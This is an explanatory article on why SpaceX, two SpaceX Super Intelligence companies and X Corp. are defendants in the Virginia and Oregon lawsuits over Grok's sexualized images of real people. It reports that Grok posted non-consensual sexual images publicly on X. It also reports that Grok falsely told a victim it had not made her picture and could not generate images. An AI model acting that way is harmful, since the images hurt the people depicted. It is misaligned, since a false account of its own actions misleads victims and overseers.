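# Why SpaceX, SpaceX Super Intelligence and X Corp. are defendants in the Virginia and Oregon Grok lawsuits

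## The two lawsuits and the four companies they name

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued four of Elon Musk's companies over sexual images of real people, some of them children, that users had made with the Grok chatbot. Two of the companies, SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (together, SpaceXSI), make up the business that develops Grok, which was called xAI until July 2026. The third, X Corp., runs the social network X, where the images spread. The fourth, Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), is the rocket and satellite company that owns both businesses.

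SpaceX is the difficult defendant because it did not yet own Grok or X during the worst of the image generation. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon relies on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people used Grok to create and post about 3 million sexualized images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February, 25 days after that period ended. However, Musk controlled both companies throughout, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026), the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, describes the purchase as a deal between entities under common control.

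### The filings

Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones sued in the Circuit Court for the City of Richmond, and Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. Both are Democrats, and they prepared the cases together. In its announcement, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office calls Oregon's case a "separate but similar action". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* that both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

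The cases are still separate. Jones is suing under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act and Rayfield under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. The Richmond judge's reading of the law does not bind the Portland judge, so a company could be dismissed from one case and remain a defendant in the other.

Both are civil suits, in which the attorney general acts for the state, not for particular victims. Nobody faces prison in them, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The states accuse the companies of promoting Grok and X as safe while leaving out the safeguards needed to make them safe. A SpaceXSI spokesperson responded the same day in a statement to Newsweek, where Silverman's article appeared, saying that the people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked to get around the company's protections. The company said it had tightened those protections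 earlier in the year.

No state had sued over Grok's images before, although several attorneys general had opened investigations, according to the Reuters report *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (Claims Journal, 2026). More than a dozen suits by individuals were already under way, as was one by Baltimore, which had sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance. Jones had sent the companies a notice on 19 October warning that he might sue, and SpaceX disclosed the notice to investors in its next quarterly filing, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*.

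### One company's model, another company's network

Grok is a family of large language models, AI systems that answer users' requests in text. People can use it inside X, in its own app or on its own website. Grok Imagine generates images and video. The states say that a setting called "Spicy" mode let users turn an existing photograph of a person into a nude or sexual image or video.

A separate private lawsuit helps explain why the states sued more than the maker of the model. A South Carolina woman posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January 2026. The next day she found that Grok had used it to generate an image of her and had posted the result publicly, according to the court filings that KQED describes. She asked X to take the image down. On these facts, xAI's model generated the image, but the original photo, the public post and the audience were all on X Corp.'s network.

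X also has far more users than Grok. Oregon cites SpaceX's own figures: about 550 million people a month used Grok or X in the year to 31 March 2026, and about 117 million had used Grok's AI features. Roughly four in five of the people a Grok image could reach were therefore not using Grok's AI. Suing only the developer would leave out the company that ran the platform where most people could see the images.

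### The four defendants

| Full legal name | Earlier name | What it does | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | X.AI Corp. (inferred) | Part of the AI business that develops Grok | SpaceX, through a holding company |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | X.AI LLC (inferred) | Part of the same business; as X.AI LLC, presented itself in court as Grok's developer | SpaceX, through a holding company |
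| X Corp. | Twitter, Inc., which merged into X Corp. in 2023 | Operates the social network X | SpaceX, through holding companies |
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | None | Launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service and owns the other three | Its shareholders, with Musk in control |

Silverman lists these four companies as defendants in the Oregon lawsuit. A report by the news agency IANS, carried by Free Press Journal, lists the same four for Virginia. Walker (2026) does too, in *Elon Musk's Tech Empire Hit With Double Lawsuit*, a RadarOnline article based on court documents from both cases. RadarOnline is a tabloid and would be weak evidence on its own, but its list matches the one from IANS.

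Neither lawsuit names Musk as a defendant, although Virginia alleges that he led the decision to build Grok's strategy around sexual content, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Unless he is added as a defendant, neither court can order him personally to pay a penalty in these cases.

The table's pairing of the two SpaceXSI companies with their earlier names is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Virginia's announcement equates xAI with SpaceX Super Intelligence in general, without matching one legal entity to another. When xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets in September 2025, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) listed the plaintiffs as X.AI Corp., a Nevada corporation, and X.AI LLC, a Nevada limited liability company. Six months later, the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) named X Corp., X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC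 and SpaceX. If the new names replace the old ones, Baltimore's list is the same as Oregon's.

The states probably sued both halves of the Grok business because an outsider cannot easily tell them apart. Both claimed a stake in the trade secrets in the OpenAI case. But Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reports that X.AI LLC went to court alone in April 2026, as "the developer of Grok", to block an AI law in Colorado. That filing is useful evidence for the states against the LLC, but it does not show which of the two employed the engineers, held the contracts with users or took the subscription money. If the states had sued only one, they would have risked learning months later that the other had done what they were suing over.

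The new name doesn't change either company's liabilities, because a renamed company is still the same legal person. If SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC is the former X.AI LLC, it is fully responsible for what X.AI LLC did in January 2026.

The states sued SpaceX, which is at the top of the chain of ownership, and the companies that ran the products. SpaceX acquired X.AI Corp. and X Corp. indirectly, by buying X.AI Holdings Corp., a holding company (one whose main business is to own other companies). X.AI Holdings Corp. had acquired X Holdings Corp., the holding company for the social network, in March 2025. Neither holding company appears among the defendants under those names.

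### What "SpaceX" and "xAI" mean in the announcements and the news

Rayfield said on the day of filing that "SpaceX allowed Grok and the X platform to create, host, and share" dangerous content. Taken literally, this accuses the parent company over its own conduct, but "SpaceX" may be only a convenient name for the whole group.

Both attorneys general use the company names loosely. Virginia's announcement describes SpaceX as the company that operates X and developed Grok, although SpaceX did not own Grok when xAI developed its image tools. Oregon's Department of Justice, in its announcement *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), uses "xAI" for the AI and social media subsidiaries together, which covers three of the four defendants.

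Reporters have generally been no better at telling the companies apart. The Reuters story first names SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. as the only company sued, then switches to "SpaceX". Stanciuc describes that corporation as the structure that houses X, xAI and Grok, which would make one defendant part of another. The Record distinguishes between SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it does not separate the corporation from the LLC.

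The group's own legal papers gave "xAI" three meanings within about four months. SpaceX's prospectus uses "SpaceX" for Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and all its consolidated subsidiaries, and "xAI" for X.AI Holdings and everything beneath it. That definition of "xAI" includes X, because X.AI Holdings had bought the social network's holding company, so Oregon's wide use of "xAI" is close to the group's own. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) defines both names much more narrowly, with "SpaceX" meaning only the Texas corporation and "xAI" only X.AI Holdings Corp. In the Colorado case, "xAI" meant X.AI LLC.

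The broad definition does little harm to investors, because they buy a share of the whole group. But a court enters judgment against specific legal entities, so a state that proves "SpaceX" misled consumers will still have to show which company made the statement.

### Why each company needs its own case

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners, even when one owner holds every share. The company holds its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. A company that owns or controls another is its parent, and the controlled company is its subsidiary. Companies under the same control are affiliates. SpaceX is the parent of the other three defendants, which are affiliates of one another.

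Because of this separation, the owners of a company do not ordinarily owe its debts, a rule called limited liability. They can usually lose only the money they put in. The rule protects a parent company in the same way as an individual shareholder, and it covers both corporations and limited liability companies (LLCs). The two forms differ mainly in tax and internal management, which matter little here.

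Suppose a company called Hill Foods runs a restaurant and owns all the shares of Hill Deliveries. A Hill Deliveries van with bad brakes hits a cyclist, who wins a $200,000 judgment against Hill Deliveries. Hill Deliveries has only $50,000. The cyclist ordinarily cannot collect the remaining $150,000 from Hill Foods, because Hill Foods is a separate legal person and did not operate the van.

The result might be different if a manager at Hill Foods, acting for Hill Foods, had told the drivers to skip the brake checks. The cyclist could then sue Hill Foods for its own carelessness. This is direct liability, the liability of a company or person for its own acts. Limited liability is no defence to it, since that rule only protects owners from someone else's debts.

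Or say Hill Foods had nothing to do with the brakes but emptied the delivery company's bank account every night to pay the restaurant's bills. A court might then decide that Hill Foods had abused the separation between the companies and could no longer rely on it. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil, and it makes the parent pay for what the subsidiary did. Courts are reluctant to do this, and full ownership alone is not enough. Veil piercing is a form of derivative liability, which rests on a relationship to the wrongdoer. A company can also take on another's liabilities by merging with it or taking over its business, which is called successor liability.

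Suppose Hill Foods bought Hill Deliveries three weeks after the accident. Hill Deliveries still owes the cyclist the full amount, because a change of shareholders does not change the debtor. Hill Foods does not owe the money merely because it bought the shares. The argument about the manager also becomes much harder to make, since Hill Foods was not yet in charge of the vans when the brakes failed.

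SpaceX is in roughly that position for the images of December and January. The states can argue that the SpaceXSI companies and X Corp. are directly liable for the whole period, because these companies built the tool or ran the network and made promises to users about safety. The states still have to prove their case against each company separately, because X Corp. does not owe an affiliate's debts any more than a parent owes a subsidiary's. Against SpaceX, they need either something SpaceX itself did or a reason to make it pay for the others. But their claims extend beyond the winter surge, since they also allege that Grok can still produce sexual images of people without their consent, and SpaceX has owned Grok since February.

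## 2023 to January 2026: xAI builds Grok and X Corp. distributes it

Musk bought Twitter for about $44 billion in late 2022 and founded X.AI Corp. in March 2023, according to the City of Baltimore's complaint. Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp. in 2023. On 12 July 2023 Musk announced the AI venture under the name xAI, according to a trademark suit by Ex Populus, which was already using that name. The same month he announced that Twitter would become X. Musk controlled both companies, but they had no common parent until 2025.

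xAI released Grok in November 2023. Baltimore describes X as one of the channels through which it reached consumers. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the lawyer Sophia Rios filed for Jane Doe, the South Carolina woman whose photo Grok altered, gives a slower sequence: Grok started on its own website and app, and reached all X users on about 6 December 2024. The dates for image generation on X are no tidier. Doe alleges that premium users could get pictures by tagging @grok from about August 2024, while KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) puts that in December 2024. Both agree that free users got the same ability only in December 2025, just before the surge.

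### The 2025 merger

On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the social network's holding company, in an all-stock deal worth about $33 billion. Baltimore alleges that the buyer was X.AI Corp., which would make one of Grok's developers the parent of X Corp. SpaceX's prospectus instead suggests a deal between holding companies, which would make X.AI Corp. and X Corp. affiliates. The prospectus is better evidence because SpaceX was describing its own group to investors, but its broad use of "xAI" leaves some doubt.

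Either way, the operating companies stayed separate. X Corp. continued to run the network, and X.AI Corp. and its wholly owned subsidiary X.AI LLC continued to develop Grok. But SpaceX now describes X to investors as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. The states could quote that as evidence that the network and the model were one business, but it would not establish which company did what in December 2025.

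### Grok Imagine and "Spicy" mode

xAI launched Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025. Eleven days earlier, Doe alleges, a senior Grok employee had written on X that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team.

Ten days after the launch, fifteen consumer and privacy groups asked attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), explains how "Spicy" worked. A user had Grok generate a picture, then chose one of four options to turn it into a video. "Spicy" was the option that could produce nudity. A journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity.

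The groups also found that, when they tested the tool on 11 August, it did not offer "Spicy" for real photos that users had uploaded. They warned that xAI could remove this restriction at any moment. Doe alleges that a user could take an existing image and make it "spicy", and Virginia and Oregon now make a similar claim. xAI may have lifted the limit in the autumn, or Doe's "existing image" may include pictures that Grok made. The states may need to establish which is true, because a tool that undresses a classmate in an uploaded photo is much harder to defend than one that animates its own drawings.

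"Spicy" mode was a feature of xAI's own app and website, but most of the Grok output the public saw that winter came from the @grok account on X.

### How a reply on X became an edited picture

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo on X. A stranger replies, tags @grok and asks for a picture of her in a bikini. xAI's model generates one from her photo and the stranger's instruction within seconds, and the @grok account posts it as a public reply under her post. Nobody asks her permission, and she may find out only when she next opens the app.

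The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), states that 95% of mentions of @grok were replies to other people's posts. In late December, X added an "edit image" button that let users alter a picture in an existing post or one they had uploaded.

A developer can stop such a picture by keeping sexual material out of the model's training data, screening the user's request, giving the model standing instructions to refuse, or running a classifier, a second program that checks the finished picture before anyone sees it. Doe alleges that xAI failed at every one of these. Her best evidence is a set of standing instructions, published by xAI, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless instructions outside the policy section provided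 otherwise. A separate safety instruction forbade child sexual abuse material.

Those controls were xAI's, but X Corp. was responsible for removing the picture once it was on X. Doe says that X first refused to remove hers, then removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She had also complained to Grok, which replied that it had not made the picture and could not generate images.

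### Who did which part of the work

xAI built the Grok model, and Doe alleges that xAI employees in California were also responsible for integrating Grok with X. Baltimore alleges that X Corp. promoted Grok to its users, hosted the pictures and provided the technical infrastructure people used to reach the image tools. The city also alleges that X Corp. took part in developing Grok. Both plaintiffs made these allegations at the start of their cases, before the companies had to hand over internal documents.

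It is less clear who ran @grok, which matters because that account posted the pictures, not the person who requested them. Doe treats the account as xAI's, but X's Safety account announced the new limits on @grok in mid-January. Doe attributes that announcement to xAI, while AI Forensics attributes it to X. An account's name would not settle the point in court, and the states will want to know whose staff could change @grok's settings.

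Customers could pay either company for Grok. xAI sold SuperGrok for $30 a month and SuperGrok Heavy for $300 in its own app, according to Doe's *Class Action Complaint*. On X, the $8 Premium subscription gave users more access to Grok and its image generator, and the $40 Premium+ subscription included SuperGrok. Doe describes the X subscriptions as xAI selling Grok through X. She does not trace which company kept the money, which will matter if a court orders anyone to give up profits.

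Users of X and Grok.com also accepted different terms. Since 15 November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in Texas courts, ABA Journal's *If you want to sue X it has to be in Texas* reports. Visitors to Grok.com came under xAI's own terms, which xAI relied on in a separate privacy case covered in PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. In Doe's case, however, xAI invokes X's terms, KQED reports, although that contract is with the social network.

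Both companies' rules put responsibility on the user. Under xAI's terms, users "own and are responsible for" what Grok generates, and X applies its ordinary content rules to AI images, according to AI Forensics. Musk likewise wrote on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

### The surge

Requests for Grok to undress people in images grew through December. On 28 December the @grok account posted an apology for generating sexualized images of two young girls. The chatbot's apology was not an admission by the company, but it made the problem public three days before it was at its worst.

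On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

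Musk's posts may not have caused the whole jump. The new editing feature arrived on 29 December, according to The Independent, only two days before his posts, which is too close to separate their effects. Free access alone is an unlikely explanation, because free users had been able to generate images since 24 December without a comparable jump.

Oregon uses an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualized ones. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the full total, the estimates are 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that appeared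 to show children.

Sampling error is a small problem. Each sampled image stands for about 231 others, so the figure for children could vary by chance between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, while the 3 million would barely change. Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more.

The definition of a sexualized image matters most. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, but also of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so an adult in an ordinary bikini counted. The researchers did not look at users' requests, so they could not tell whether an image was an altered photo of a real person, or whether that person had agreed to it. The number of non-consensual images, which is closer to what the states complain about, must be lower than the estimated three million sexualized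 images, and nobody has published a good figure for it.

Two other counts suggest that the general scale is right:

| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or about 1.8 million |
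| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, with no estimated total |

The Times used two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Its figure is lower partly because it left out men and children. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire, so the 2% figure cannot confirm the estimate of 23,000.

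AI Forensics also reports that simple requests worked, so users did not have to circumvent any protections. This weakens the former xAI's answer to the states' lawsuits, which is that people worked to get around its protections. Both could be true of different images, but simple requests seem to have been more common.

All three counts cover only X, so they leave out what people made privately in the Grok app and on its website, where AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found far more explicit material.

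### The January restrictions

On 8 January, or 9 January in some accounts, image generation through @grok became a paid feature. Users without an X subscription who asked for an image got a message with a link to buy one. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make the same kinds of images. Doe cites researchers who estimated that Grok was producing 1,500 sexualized deepfakes an hour on 9 January.

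In mid-January X went further and said it would no longer let anyone use @grok to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of @grok images showing people in minimal attire had already dropped from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Doe alleges that the new block applied only in some places and did nothing to stop the images across the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the measured fall.

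The restrictions did not reach Grok's own app or website, so xAI still had a tool that could make sexualized images of children after the surge ended. On 15 January, 29% of such images in the Center's sample were still accessible on X Corp.'s network, according to Engadget.

### Whom the first complaints named

The first complaints went mainly to xAI. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued it in New York on 15 January over images of her, some made from childhood photos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Eight US senators had written to X and other technology companies two days earlier, according to The National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

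On 23 January, 35 attorneys general, including those of Virginia and Oregon, sent a joint letter to xAI. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026), they asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), remove the material Grok had already produced, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

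Only the first of these is solely the model developer's responsibility. X Corp. removes posts and disciplines X users. The attorneys general evidently meant "xAI" to cover both businesses, and Wisconsin's announcement describes it as the owner of both. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* addresses the same demands to X in one paragraph and to xAI in another. Using the names loosely did no harm in the letter because the attorneys general were only requesting answers.

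Doe filed her class action in federal court in California the same day, naming only X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC as defendants. She alleges, among other things, that Grok is a defective product and that its makers were negligent. She did not sue X Corp., although she says X at first refused to take her picture down. A plausible reason is that US law strongly protects online services from liability for content that other people supply, and suing the company whose model made the picture avoids some of that difficulty.

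Three more plaintiffs have since joined. KQED reports that one of them alleges her father used Grok to turn images of her as a minor into sexual ones, and that the results never appeared on X. She is not alleged to be an X user, and her case shows why the developer can be sued on its own.

Neither the letter nor the class action targeted SpaceX, whose purchase of xAI took effect ten days later. When Baltimore sued in March, it named both SpaceX and X Corp. as defendants.

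## February to October 2026: SpaceX buys xAI, lists its shares and renames the AI company

SpaceX signed an agreement to buy X.AI Holdings Corp., the holding company above Grok and X, on 31 January 2026, eight days after 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok's images. The purchase took effect on 2 February. SpaceX almost certainly knew about the legal disputes over the images. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, mentioned both Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit and a demand by California's attorney general that xAI stop the images immediately.

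SpaceX's liability for xAI's legal troubles depends largely on how the deal was structured, and SpaceX chose a structure that let it own xAI without merging with it. A buyer does not become liable for a company's legal troubles just by knowing about them.

### A merger in two steps

The simplest deal would have merged X.AI Holdings Corp. straight into SpaceX. X.AI Holdings would have disappeared, and SpaceX would have owed everything it had owed. Instead, SpaceX set up two empty companies in Nevada and put them in between. The merger agreement that SpaceX later published with its prospectus gives the sequence:

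1. K2 Merger Sub Inc., an empty corporation, merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. The empty corporation disappeared. X.AI Holdings Corp. survived as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and its former shareholders received SpaceX shares.
2. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, an empty limited liability company. This time X.AI Holdings Corp. disappeared. The LLC survived under a new name, X.AI Holdings LLC, and SpaceX owned all of it.

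Lawyers call the first step a reverse triangular merger. It is triangular because it involves the buyer, the target and an empty subsidiary of the buyer, and reverse because the target survives the merger.

The parties added the follow-up merger into an LLC so that the two steps would count as a single tax-free reorganization under a 2001 ruling by the US tax authority. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) had suggested this structure in March, before the agreement was public, based partly on Nevada company filings. It also cites a Reuters report that the two-step process avoided breaching conditions in xAI's loans and kept a limited liability shield between SpaceX and xAI. That legal separation is now an obstacle for the states.

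SpaceX now owns X.AI Holdings LLC, which in turn owns the two Grok companies and, probably still through X Holdings Corp., X Corp.

Nevada records list SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, according to B2B News' *SpaceX absorbs xAI before IPO* (2026). A managing member of an LLC is an owner who also runs it, so SpaceX is formally in charge of the holding company. This helps the states only to a limited extent, because the holding company does not develop Grok or operate X. They would still need evidence that SpaceX made decisions for the subsidiaries that do.

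In July 2025, before the merger, SpaceX committed to invest $2 billion in xAI, probably for a stake of less than 5%, according to TaxProf Blog. If SpaceX held those shares during the surge of images, it was then a minor shareholder in Grok's developer. A stake of that size would not by itself have made SpaceX liable for Grok or given the company any say over it.

### Who owed what afterwards

Under the merger agreement, Nevada law determines the legal effects of both steps. Nevada's merger statute transfers all the liabilities of the company that disappears to the surviving company, and pending lawsuits can continue against the survivor. X.AI Holdings LLC therefore owes whatever X.AI Holdings Corp. owed. SpaceX was a party to the agreement but did not merge with another company, so the statute does not transfer those liabilities to it.

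X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC and X Corp. did not merge with another company either. Only the ownership above them changed, so each kept its existing liabilities. Mealey's reports that X.AI LLC sued Colorado in its own name on 9 April, which would make little sense if SpaceX had absorbed it nine weeks earlier.

SpaceX did take on some obligations directly, all of them concerning shares. Options to buy xAI shares became options to buy SpaceX shares. Investors who had agreed in December 2025 to buy new xAI shares, but had not yet done so, got the right to buy SpaceX shares instead. The agreement has no article under which SpaceX takes over xAI's debts or lawsuits, and SpaceX can argue that the parties wrote down the obligations it was assuming and left the rest with xAI.

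The agreement required little of xAI for such a large purchase. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and TaxProf Blog notes that no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair. xAI's formal assurances to SpaceX have headings for xAI's organization, its shares and its authority to make the deal, but none for pending lawsuits or compliance with the law. The assurances expired when the deal closed. An unrelated buyer would normally want promises about known lawsuits and a way to recover money if those promises proved false.

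Musk controlled both sides, which may explain why SpaceX did without such protection. This does not move any liability from xAI to SpaceX, but a state could use it to argue that the two companies did not deal with each other as independent businesses.

SpaceX later paid off debts that it did not originally owe. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI's holding company as "saddled with billions of dollars in debt" when SpaceX bought it. Companies below it in the group owed some of that debt. X.AI LLC and a financing affiliate had issued $3 billion of notes at 12.5% interest, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports that SpaceX took out a $20 billion short-term loan to repay the old debt.

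SpaceX had a commercial reason to refinance xAI's debts on its own credit, since the new loan was much cheaper. Paying a subsidiary's lenders does not commit a parent company to paying everyone else with a claim against the subsidiary. Even so, the refinancing would make it awkward for SpaceX to emphasize that it is separate from xAI.

### Common control and combined accounts

In its prospectus, SpaceX treats its purchase of xAI and xAI's 2025 purchase of X as deals between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the target before and after each deal.

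A company that buys another normally includes the new subsidiary's sales and losses only from the day of the purchase. But if the same person already controlled both companies ("common control"), US accounting rules treat the deal as a rearrangement of that person's holdings, and the buyer must restate its past accounts as if the companies had already been together. SpaceX did this for all the periods in its prospectus.

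If a customer paid xAI $30 for a month of SuperGrok in December 2025, SpaceX's recast accounts include that $30 in SpaceX's 2025 revenue, even though SpaceX did not yet own xAI.

SpaceX's accounts include Grok's 2025 results, but this does not show that SpaceX was running Grok in 2025. Consolidated accounts add up the figures of a parent and its subsidiaries as though they were one business, so that investors can see what the whole group earns and owes. They do not change which company owes each debt. In the earlier example, Hill Foods would have to include the delivery company's debt to the injured cyclist in its consolidated accounts, but the cyclist still could not collect it from Hill Foods.

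For federal income tax, an LLC with a single owner ordinarily counts as part of its owner. TaxProf Blog explains that a deal of this kind lets the parent acquire the target's assets for tax purposes while still being shielded from the target's liabilities. SpaceX and X.AI Holdings LLC can therefore be one taxpayer and share consolidated accounts while remaining separately liable for their debts.

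The phrase "common control" describes Musk's power over both SpaceX and xAI. It is not evidence that SpaceX had any power over xAI in January, and if anything it supports a case against Musk himself.

Courts sometimes ignore these boundaries. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of SpaceX's Starlink business over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and its prospectus describes X as "only affiliated with Mr. Musk". SpaceX warned investors that other governments might do the same. An American court would ordinarily need grounds to pierce the corporate veil, and common ownership by Musk would not be enough.

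### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX filed an amended prospectus on 1 June. In it, SpaceX warned that material produced by its AI, including Grok, could be harmful or illegal, or that people could use it for improper purposes. It said it had already faced investigations and litigation over such claims and that more could follow.

SpaceX also told investors that it might not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties did with its AI. SpaceXSI took a similar position in its public answer to the states in November, when it blamed users for getting around its protections. But in the same passage to investors, SpaceX admitted that it might fail to find and fix problems with its AI before they arose. The states could quote that admission, although a general warning about technical failures is much weaker evidence than an internal message about "Spicy" mode would be.

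In the prospectus, "we" and "SpaceX" both refer to the whole group, which limits how the states can use the document. The statement that "we" have faced investigations does not show which company was investigated. SpaceX also warned that "we may assume unexpected obligations" from the businesses it buys, including litigation. This does not prove that SpaceX had assumed xAI's liabilities, though a plaintiff might quote it as proof. The warning describes only what could happen, and "we" includes X.AI Holdings LLC.

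What SpaceX told investors about management is more useful to the states. It said it had taken "significant steps to integrate xAI's operations into our broader corporate structure", including installing a management team and introducing controls suited to a larger organization, though many of the steps were unfinished. In this passage "we" can hardly mean xAI alone. If SpaceX chose the people and controls responsible for Grok after February, that gives the states a starting point for arguing that SpaceX was itself responsible for what Grok did from then on. SpaceX will answer that every parent company chooses its subsidiaries' managers. The passage also doesn't help the states with the images from December and January, which predate the purchase.

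SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, raising about $75 billion, and expected trading to begin on 12 June, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

As a listed company, SpaceX has to report on its lawsuits every quarter. Its first such report, on 4 August, covered litigation over Grok's sexualized deepfakes along with privacy and patent disputes, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026). MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable losses in all its litigation.

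### From xAI to SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI

On 6 May Musk wrote on X that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become SpaceXAI, which he described as "the AI products from SpaceX". The new name already appeared that day in an announcement on xAI's website about renting computing power to the AI company Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026).

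Musk's statement would help the states considerably if he meant it literally. If SpaceX had dissolved (legally closed down) the Grok companies and taken over their products and staff, it would have become Grok's developer and would be directly liable for what Grok produced after that.

The events of the following months look much more like a change of brand than a dissolution. SpaceXAI announced its new name and logo on X on Monday 6 July, two months after Musk's post. ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* cites a report by the financial site Stocktwits that the name had not yet appeared in corporate filings. SpaceX may have been slow with the paperwork, but a company that has not filed a new name has probably not taken the more difficult step of dissolving itself.

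After the July announcement, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called X "a Product by SpaceXAI, a division of SpaceX", according to Social Media Today. This description was also misleading, because a division is legally just a department of a company. Unlike a subsidiary, it cannot own property or owe money, so the company is liable for everything it does. Bier was probably not trying to describe the legal structure, since the full version of the name also included "Formerly Twitter" and "Acquired by xAI".

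The name SpaceXAI lasted about three months. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October an X user asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change". He gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

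Seven weeks later Oregon sued SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Their names suggest that Musk never dissolved the company, because a company that had closed down in the spring would have had no reason to adopt a name he announced in October. Their inclusion in Silverman's list of defendants is weaker evidence, because a plaintiff can often sue a dissolved company.

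X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC may have renamed themselves after 4 October, or SpaceX may have created two new companies and moved the Grok business into them, but renaming is much more likely. The new pair, like the old one, consists of one corporation and one LLC, and The Record describes SpaceX Super Intelligence as formerly xAI. If SpaceX had moved the business into new companies, the states would have had good reason to sue the old ones as well. Nevada's company register should settle the question, because a renamed company keeps its original formation date.

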